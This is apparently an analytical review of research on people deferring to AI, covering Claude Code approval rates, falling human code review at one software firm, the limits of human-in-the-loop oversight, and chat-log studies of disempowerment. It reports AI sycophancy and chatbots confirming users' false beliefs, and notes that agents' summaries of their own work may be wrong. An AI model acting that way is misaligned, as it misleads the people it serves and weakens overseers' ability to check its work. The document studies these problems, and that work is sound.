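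In a hypothetical recruitment market, recruiters at traditional agencies write their own assessments of candidates, while those at assisted agencies have a chatbot draft them. The chatbot gives more weight to polish than the recruiters would if they thought about it, but they are too busy to notice. If the assisted agencies start with 10% of the market and grow 30% a year relative to the others, they will have about 60% of it after ten years. By then, most candidates face a standard that few recruiters believe in, even though no recruiter has changed their mind about polish and people inside the assisted agencies defer no more often than they did at the start.

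In this account, deferring to AI causes the drift and competition spreads it. For it to spread, the teams' output would have to drift in a similar direction and customers would have to put up with it. If polished candidates turn out to be bad at their jobs, employers will notice and return to traditional agencies. Drift is more likely to last in qualities that customers can't see or don't pay for, such as whether an agency treated the rejected candidates fairly. Sharma and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their study of chat transcripts has no data on what such teams produce or who wins the business.

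### Approving what a coding agent does

Software is the best place to look for evidence because programmers have handed the most work to agents. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before each action, but users could let it approve its own actions.

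Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the product's logs to measure how often people let Claude run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1%, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks better models can't fully explain this growth, because it didn't jump when new models came out.

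Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right. According to the study, some were probably just adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen on the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

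Later figures suggest that users save their attention for the bigger questions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Plans contain most of the important choices, so someone who approves individual actions with little scrutiny but challenges the plan has kept a good deal of control.

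The same announcement replaced permission requests with an automated check. This has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. One reason for the change was that the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own experiment. Another was higher output. Anthropic says that, among business customers, those using the check complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the product and the keenest teams may have switched first, so the true gain could be smaller. But a manager who believes the figure has a strong reason to leave the check on. The default is the same however carefully a user had been reading the requests.

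### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

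The company approached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues associate AI use with an increase of about 1.5 times, after allowing for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company couldn't check code as fast as it could now write it. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Software took over much of the reviewing:

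| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were working harder than before. On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests, even though the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, because the total had grown so much. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

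He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. The data also come from a single firm that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it. The review figures show a trend but don't isolate its cause.

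With those limits, the result is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Even a reviewer who read every line as carefully as in 2024 would have seen a shrinking share of the code. Deference may also have contributed. The typical reviewer's silent approvals doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, and which silent approvals followed a careful reading can't be determined from the records. But people still held power. An executive set the target, and the company chose the review software and could switch it off.

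Other studies support the idea that the volume of code is driving the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found in interviews that this growing volume may be leading teams to adopt AI review. In its survey, 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, so most of them don't think they are simply deferring.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts cause most of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, the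 human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A general decline in people's willingness to check would have shown up more evenly across contributors.

### Why a human in the loop often can't oversee

The usual safeguard against this is a "human in the loop", someone who monitors the system and can approve, correct or stop what it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, argues that the job is often impossible as companies now design it.

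The person overseeing an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so she has a reason to approve what it does. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and its summary of what it did may be wrong. It asks for her approval so often that she stops paying attention. Over months she also loses some of the skill she would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this last problem as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare times it fails.

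Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop in training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals will make agents' plans more fluent and easier to skim, but not necessarily better. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and has no measurements of it.

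They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but the Claude Code logs partly support the objection, since experienced users interrupted more and users in general rejected many plans. People may be adapting by checking fewer things and choosing better which ones to check.

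*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, goes further and calls human-in-the-loop oversight incoherent for much of what general-purpose AI does. It argues that an analyst can properly verify an AI's analysis only by redoing it, which cancels the time saved. This overstates the problem, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. A detective can confirm in a minute that a phone number the AI found in ten thousand pages belongs to the suspect. But the paper's argument holds for questions such as whether the AI missed anything, which she can't check that quickly.

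Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, making them do some of the work without AI, and dropping targets that reward sheer volume. Most of these take time. A firm that adopts them alone loses time that its rivals don't, which is the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A law can spread the burden more evenly, and the European Union's AI Act already requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But "effective" is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily see that a reviewer signed off on a decision. To find out whether the reviewer would have caught a mistake, the inspector would need a test like the one Mitchell and colleagues also propose, which is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer finds.

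## The view that deferring to AI is mostly harmless or enlarges agency

Most patients would take a plausible but wrong dose if a doctor prescribed it, so they would fail a test of whether they catch planted errors. Few people conclude that patients have lost control of their lives, because patients choose to rely on someone who knows more than they do and are usually healthier for it.

People who think deferring to AI is mostly harmless generally draw on the same four claims: relying on a better source is rational, losing a skill doesn't matter if a tool does the job, people spend the time they save on bigger things, and earlier fears of this kind did not come true. Few writers defend all four, and some of the best arguments for them come from people who also worry about AI.

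### Relying on a source that knows better

Zagzebski (2014) provides the philosophical groundwork for this view in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, which summarises and defends her book on believing things because someone else believes them. Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question rather than add to them. This is justified by the person's own careful judgment that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. Someone who defers in this way therefore still governs herself. The authority doesn't have to be human, and one of Zagzebski's examples is GPS.

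Zagzebski draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to explain why someone might set aside their own reasons when they could weigh them. Raz argued that people who only partly follow a better judge are right less often than people who follow it completely. Suppose the hiring manager has to predict whether each candidate will last a year. She is right 70% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 34 of every 100 candidates, and the chatbot will be right about 27 of those. She will be right 90% of the time if she always follows it, but only 80% of the time if she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random.

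But she may be able to tell when she is right and the chatbot is wrong. If she overruled it only about candidates whose work she had seen herself, she might do better than 90%. Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that neither replacing one's reasons nor adding to them is right as a general policy. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes an experiment that supports this. People were better than an AI at telling similar birds apart, and when they could see its suggestions, the pair did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, and there people made the results worse by overruling it too often. People seem to defer well when they are already good at the task, so letting the skill lapse may make them worse at deciding when to defer.

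Lange applies the argument to AI and finds that it looks even stronger at first, because some systems outperform human experts and never get tired. He still rejects full replacement, partly because users may assume such an accurate system has already considered whatever they know. He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because they would need to be consistently accurate in a defined domain and users would need some way to notice their failures. A well-tested program for reading medical scans comes close to meeting these conditions, much closer than a chatbot that answers questions about scans, marriages and tax. Yet people already treat chatbots as authorities on tasks as different as rewording emails and assessing job applications, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026).

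*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that AI systems can't have genuine expertise at all. Zagzebski's argument probably survives this, because her account doesn't require an authority to be an expert. Baril points out in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, that even thermometers count as authorities on her account.

### Questions with no answer key

The chatbot's 90% figure is meaningful only because someone can wait a year and see who is still in the job. Nobody can check in the same way whether a town should value its forest above new jobs, so a chatbot's good record on facts is weak evidence that it answers such questions well.

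Zagzebski extends her argument to moral beliefs. Her second test for authority is whether a belief taken from the authority will survive one's own careful reflection better than a belief one works out alone. A man who takes a friend's advice to forgive his brother, and still agrees with it ten years later, has some evidence that the friend is wise. But Zagzebski accepts that nobody can acquire moral understanding just by being told. Baril adds that understanding one's own reasons on important matters seems to be part of living well, so it may be rational for some people to work those matters out for themselves.

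Chatbots also make unusual moral advisers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models defend their moral verdicts well under critical questioning, but notes that the same models failed tests of whether those verdicts were coherent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as able to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. That range helps a user who wants to hear several sides, but a user who adopts the first answer may end up with a view that depends on how she happened to word the question. If she then asks the chatbot whether she was right, she is no longer testing the belief against her own reflection.

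Defenders can reply that people have always taken their values from parents, churches and newspapers, few of which offered to argue the other side. This is a fair point about any one person, but many more people can share an AI adviser. If a thousand patients have a thousand doctors, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a treatment, about a hundred patients get bad advice and the rest can warn them. If all thousand use one system with the same error rate, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everyone does. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but a second opinion no longer helps because it comes from the same system. Lange would have users hold back when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, but here there would be no such disagreement to alert them.

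Real doctors aren't independent of one another either, since they read the same textbooks. A company can also correct a shared system for everyone at once, provided someone notices the mistake.

### Stars, sextants and satellites

Sailors once steered by the stars, then used sextants and now use satellites. Appiah thinks that in such changes, individual skill tends to decline while overall performance improves. A captain who can't use a sextant can still choose to sail to Rotterdam and get there. If agency is the ability to get where one wants to go, lacking that skill doesn't reduce her agency.

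Navigation skill probably fades with GPS use. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Louisa Dahmani and Veronique Bohbot found that people with stronger GPS habits had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They also followed people over time and concluded that GPS use causes the decline. *How is GPS used?* cites studies in which people who depend on GPS also explore their surroundings less. However, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older people who relied more on GPS reported a worse sense of direction but did no worse on objective tests. They may have learned to navigate before GPS was common, so the result might not hold for younger people.

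The loss usually does people little harm, because they have their phones with them. Tim Requarth describes an exception in The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, drawing on an ethnography of Inuit hunters in the Canadian Arctic. Rifles and snowmobiles had already changed how the hunters worked, but they still needed to know the land. GPS made it possible to travel while knowing almost nothing about it. During a search in a blizzard, an elder realised that the GPS route led straight towards dangerous ice, and he guided the search party by the wind and snowdrifts instead.

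But one elder was enough, and defenders can argue that a society may keep a skill in reserve without everyone having it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, announced its return as a precaution in case a ship's navigation systems fail. Appiah thinks a fleet may need only a few sailors who can do it.

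A bigger weakness of the GPS comparison is that it works well for an AI that books a manager's flights but poorly for one that helps her decide what to want. Drivers choose their own destination, and they usually find out on arrival if GPS has misled them. A manager who asks a chatbot what kind of person her team needs is partly asking what her goal should be, and she will never see how the candidate she rejected would have done.

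### Where the saved time goes

Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* starts from Aristotle's belief that most people are too busy surviving to lead a life of contemplation. If AI does the lower-order mental work, a researcher who used to spend hours looking for sources can spend that time thinking about what the sources mean.

Appiah gives earlier examples of machines taking over people's work. Accountants who no longer had to add up columns by hand could spend more time on tax strategy. He also cites Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who visited American pulp mills in the 1980s as computers took over the controls. One operator told her that "just thinking has become part of my job", but another compared the work to riding a powerful horse while someone behind held the reins.

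Which of these a worker gets depends a good deal on who controls the saved time. An accountant with her own practice can spend a spare hour on tax strategy, but a clerk with a quota may just be given more columns. Requarth makes a similar point about dishwashers, which didn't reduce total housework because economic pressures and social norms led people to fill the saved time with more of it. At the software company that doubled its output, AI sped up coding, and each reviewer had twice as much to review.

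People can gain agency even if they spend the time AI saves them on ordinary things. Valerie, a budget worker in Singapore whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, said AI let her take two-hour lunches with her colleagues. If that is how she wants to spend her day, she has gained agency. A more serious problem is that small choices can be practice for large ones. A manager who lets the chatbot pick the interns has more time to choose a deputy but less practice at choosing people.

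### Writing, calculators and search

Writing, calculators and Google all raised fears of mental decline, but none of them led to a collapse in human thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful and let them mistake the appearance of understanding for understanding itself. Engineers later worried that calculators would destroy their feel for numbers, and in the 2000s headlines carried warnings about "Your Brain on Google".

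The critics of writing were partly right. Appiah notes that poets once knew whole epics by heart and that writing made this unnecessary. He also mentions a study in which people sometimes remembered where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. Defenders of deferring to AI can accept such losses, because they only need the gains to be larger. The gains from writing included written law, reliable history and science.

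The argument is weaker as a forecast, because its examples come from tools that societies kept and came to like. A society ruined by its tools would leave few people to write about the harm. Three good outcomes would be weak evidence even without this selection. If one in five such technologies ended badly, three chosen at random would still all turn out well about half the time.

Past alarms about new technology may also have helped. An essay in Fast Company Middle East credits past successes to institutions that people built in response to new technology, such as peer review and the seminar. Defenders can answer that people can build such institutions again, and that AI tutors that offer hints instead of answers are an early attempt. But Appiah thinks the speed and intimacy of the new tools are unprecedented. He calls most loss of skill benign, except the loss of judgment, imagination and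 empathy, which he regards as daily practices that a few specialists can't keep up for everyone else.

### What 51 daily users reported

The most direct support for this view comes from a study of people who use chatbots every day, which Beacock and colleagues published in July 2026. Google funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. From April to July 2025, they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In 12 cases they also brought in a friend or relative to compare accounts, and they interviewed 12 participants again later.

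Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Liam (all names are pseudonyms), an American, fixed a broken door after sending AI a photo of a part he couldn't name. Charmaine, in Singapore, said that drafting emails with AI had won her higher pay and the respect of male colleagues. Koh, whose son is autistic, learned enough to judge clinicians' expertise. Koh's case supports this view well, because people who don't defer to AI often defer to somebody else, and here AI helped a parent defer less.

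Mistakes rarely stop people from using a chatbot. One promised Rhonda, a business owner, a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that people defer to a source because it has proved reliable. But people can keep using a chatbot without deferring to it. Sal, a medical student, kept using one that had invented a figure, and said he had never trusted it.

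People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. People who doubted their own judgment often deferred more. One of them, Lila, got stuck revising the same emails because she assumed the chatbot wrote better than she did. Few participants felt any more able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself.

Interviews can't show whether Charmaine got her raise because of AI, or how well she would write without it. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory or come with a later loss of ability. Some may also be relative, since polished emails will help Charmaine less once all her colleagues send them. Because the researchers recruited daily users, they would have missed people who tried chatbots, felt worse and stopped. A person whose values had shifted under a chatbot's influence might also sincerely report getting more of what she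 wanted.

### What should change a defender's mind

A defender of this view who relies on users' reports of feeling capable should compare those users several years later with similar people who used AI less. If the users who felt most capable had no better work, health or relationships than the comparison group, and struggled more without AI, their feeling of agency would be poor evidence of actual agency.

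The argument from reliability would be seriously weakened if people followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones, because that would mean they were deferring for some reason other than accuracy. Time diaries could undermine the claim about larger choices if they showed that people spent most of the hours they saved on work that someone else had set. The comparison with navigation would fail if organisations found during an outage that they had nobody left who could do the job.

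Researchers could also test whether AI influences which goals people pursue. They could randomly assign people to assistants with opposite leans on questions such as whether to change careers or how to vote on the forest, then see what those people do months later. If people's choices followed the lean of their assigned assistant, and they still described those choices as entirely their own, defenders could no longer say that the assistant was only helping people pursue goals they already had.

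## How often people hand their judgment to a chatbot

The argument that small acts of deference add up starts from the claim that people often defer to AI on things that matter. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest evidence is a study published in January 2026, in which Sharma and colleagues searched chat logs for conversations that could leave someone situationally disempowered in their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

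The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after the conversation. They draw a comparison with doctors, who all have the potential to disempower patients because they control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their illnesses, though most doctors do not disempower their patients.

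They rated three kinds of potential. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could give the user false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user is handing moral judgments to the AI, and action distortion potential means the same for decisions and actions that involve the user's values. Each has four levels, which these examples from the rating instructions illustrate:

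| Level | Reality | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A user fears that headaches mean a brain tumour. The AI says this is unlikely and recommends a doctor. | The AI offers several perspectives and helps the user clarify their own values. | The AI helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks. |
| Mild | The AI doesn't correct a mistaken statistic. | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values. | The user asks, "should I send this now?" |
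| Moderate | A user suspects a neighbour of spying through the television. The AI calls this "absolutely possible". | The user asks the AI to say whether they are a good person. | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions. |
| Severe | A user describes messages from their dead mother. The AI confirms that they are real and advises following them. | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance. | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. |

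### How Claude rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. This left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for the three kinds of potential and for four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. Finally, it summarised the behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

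To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

These checks are too small to make the severe rates precise. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,100 conversations, roughly 1% of those it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Opus could also have missed severe cases. It rated about five times as many conversations moderate, and if a fifth of those were really severe, the true severe rate would be about double. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as precise.

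### Rare overall, common in talk about relationships

Severe cases were rare for all three kinds. The rates below combine the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary of it:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Actual harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none |
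| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Action distortion is the kind closest to everyday deference. It was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, where people hand over some significant decisions while still running their own lives.

The harm figures are probably too low, because Opus could detect harm only if the user came back to the same conversation and revealed it. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements, mostly kept believing them and so had no regret to report.

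The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships nearer 9.5%.) The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of use, was under 1%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for. In its March usage report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations had grown from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai use between November 2025 and February 2026. A shift like that could raise the overall rate even if neither Claude nor any individual user behaved differently.

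People asked Claude questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer, so Claude rarely had to pressure them. When Claude encouraged a false belief, it mostly did so by agreeing with something the user already suspected, and seldom by inventing facts. In the most extreme cases of action distortion, people had Claude write nearly every message to a romantic interest, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

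### A rise with no established cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had shared with the company by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People may have been handing over more of their judgment, but the mix of conversations that users chose to rate may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about basic failures and 20, or 2%, have moderate or severe potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations make up 3.3% of the new total of 600.

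Vulnerable people may also have become more likely to leave ratings, or users may have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within those subjects. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at about the time of the sharpest increase. But the increase took several months, and a change in the models' behaviour alone should have shown up almost at once. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

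### What users approved of

For all three kinds, users in the same feedback data gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but still above average when they had acted on false beliefs.

A company that trained its models to earn thumbs up might therefore teach them to take over people's judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested a related possibility with a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much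 less common. On this evidence, training on these scores doesn't push models strongly towards disempowering people, but it doesn't correct the problem either.

### From conversations to people

A low rate can still produce many cases. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues consider the assumed 100 million conservative because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

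The number of people affected is harder to estimate. If someone had 1,000 conversations a year, or about three a day, and each had an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, the chance of at least one severe conversation in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^1000, or about 53%. A regular user would then normally have a severe conversation every couple of years.

But the conversations almost certainly aren't independent. Among 1,000 such users, the same rate gives 760 severe conversations a year. If these are spread at random, about 530 people have at least one. If the people affected have 20 each, there are only 38 of them, fewer than 4% of users. A study of individual conversations can't distinguish these two cases.

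There are good reasons to expect these conversations to cluster among the same people. Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed vulnerable or dependent on Claude, and a person may stay vulnerable for months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, over hundreds of conversations, within months. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. One badly affected person can therefore contribute hundreds of conversations, but we can't tell from these logs how many such people there are.

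The difference matters for the accumulation argument. If 4% of users are deeply affected, they and their families have a serious problem, but the other 96% can still notice and object. If half of all users are affected once or twice a year, each may suffer little harm, but the effect on public opinion could be larger.

To find out, researchers would need to follow a random sample of people, count how many conversations each person has in a year and how many of them are severe, and compare their later decisions with those of similar people who used AI less. They would also need to include other chatbots, since people can use more than one.

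Parts of this are already possible. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's sessions. If the company rated 20 ordinary chats from each of 9,700 people in the same way, it would find about 150 severe conversations at the December rate. If severe conversations occurred independently, only about one person would have two or more, so finding even a dozen such people would be strong evidence that these conversations are concentrated among certain people.

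Researchers can also ask people to donate their records. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used European data protection law to collect 138,000 conversations from donors' ChatGPT histories, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Researchers can follow donors for years this way, but people with embarrassing histories may be less willing to volunteer. Company data avoid that problem but raise privacy concerns. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a longitudinal analysis that includes conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures aggregated over more than 200 users.

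### Deference that nobody would regret

Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as a harm in itself, so even perfect data on disempowerment would miss most of it. Suppose the hiring manager rejects whichever candidate the chatbot names. If what it tells her is accurate and she is happy with the result, she has no false beliefs and hasn't acted against her values. Her chat might be rated "mild", or the first filter might remove it. If managers at a thousand firms did the same, a chatbot could decide who gets hired across an industry without adding any severe cases to the data.

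The study also covers only consumer chats, so it leaves out work done by agents such as Claude Code.

We therefore can't use the severe rate to estimate how often people defer on things that matter. It could be low even if people defer a great deal, and a small group of people in crisis could make it high.

### How often people ask for advice

Requests for advice are closer to ordinary deference. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, the user asked what they personally should do. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

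The 6% is a share of conversations, and the share of people who ever ask for advice must be higher. Someone who had 200 conversations a year and asked for advice at that rate would do so about once a month. But people may not follow the advice they ask for, and Anthropic couldn't see what they did next or whom they would have asked instead. About 22% mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Some said they were using Claude because they couldn't afford or get access to a professional, so they may have had little other advice to compare with its answers.

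Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of the advice conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A user who argues with Claude to test its advice may therefore be showing it what she wants to hear.

The June report found that guidance was the main output in 11% of conversations. This doesn't show growth from 6%, because the report used a different definition and also included Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks.

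### How much work people hand over

Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" when the user hands over a complete task with little further input. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%. This apparent trend towards delegation didn't continue on Claude.ai. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of conversations as collaborative and 45% as automated, a category that includes directive use and had fallen by four percentage points. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reported that the collaborative share reached 53% in February 2026.

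People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to give it directive tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that people hand over more as they get used to AI, although users who came to dislike Claude would have left before the data were collected.

But chat may look more collaborative partly because delegated work has moved elsewhere. Anthropic's March report describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to the company's programming interface, which carries much of Claude Code's traffic and lets businesses build Claude into their own software. In the June data, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the typical Claude Code session that produced one. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output. About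 two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of task, and the rest because they used it for different things.

Directive use is also a poor measure of deference. Someone who asks Claude for a translation may not be handing over any decision that matters, while someone who has a long, collaborative conversation with it about their marriage can end up doing whatever it suggests.

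### What outside researchers found

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. In spring 2026, it let three outside groups study its data using their own questions: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the arrangement. Claude answered each group's questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the totals. They were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked.

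In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group of Shao, Zhao and colleagues examined how much was at stake and who was in charge. They report that 56% of tasks were at least "consequential", meaning that they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could be costly. That figure excludes the third of conversations with no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. This supports part of the accumulation argument, since it shows that people bring important matters to chatbots.

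The same data also support the argument's critics. The human led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude did most or all of the work in 18%. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the most trivial tasks but only 13% of the most serious ones.

A person can lead a conversation with a chatbot and still leave the decision to it. Claude took charge in only 5% of conversations about personal medical guidance, but a patient can ask good questions about a drug and then take whatever dose Claude recommends. Many of the people in Sharma and colleagues' severe cases were also actively directing their conversations.

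People reworked Claude's output less often in high-stakes tasks than in consequential ones (52% against 60%), and asked it to explain itself more often (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues describe this as close scrutiny in one part of their paper and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. Either could be right, since someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may be looking for mistakes or may have given up on judging it herself.

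The classifications are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. For each question, the researchers compared the AI's answers with their own on ten public conversations. Agreement was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. Testing the revised instructions on new conversations would have been a better check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in almost any conversation if the question requires it to. The Stanford scales and Sharma and colleagues' severity scale reduce this risk by letting Claude report nothing of concern.

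None of the three groups could follow users over time, because each study drew a separate random sample of conversations. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Of the three, only METR has data from Claude Code, and it is using that data to estimate how much time the agent saves, not which decisions people leave to the agent.

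## Whether people who use AI still check and decide

Chat logs seldom show whether the user checked the answer. Experiments can, because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong or has randomly chosen which option the AI will favour. Psychologists ran such experiments with flight simulators decades before chatbots were widely used.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

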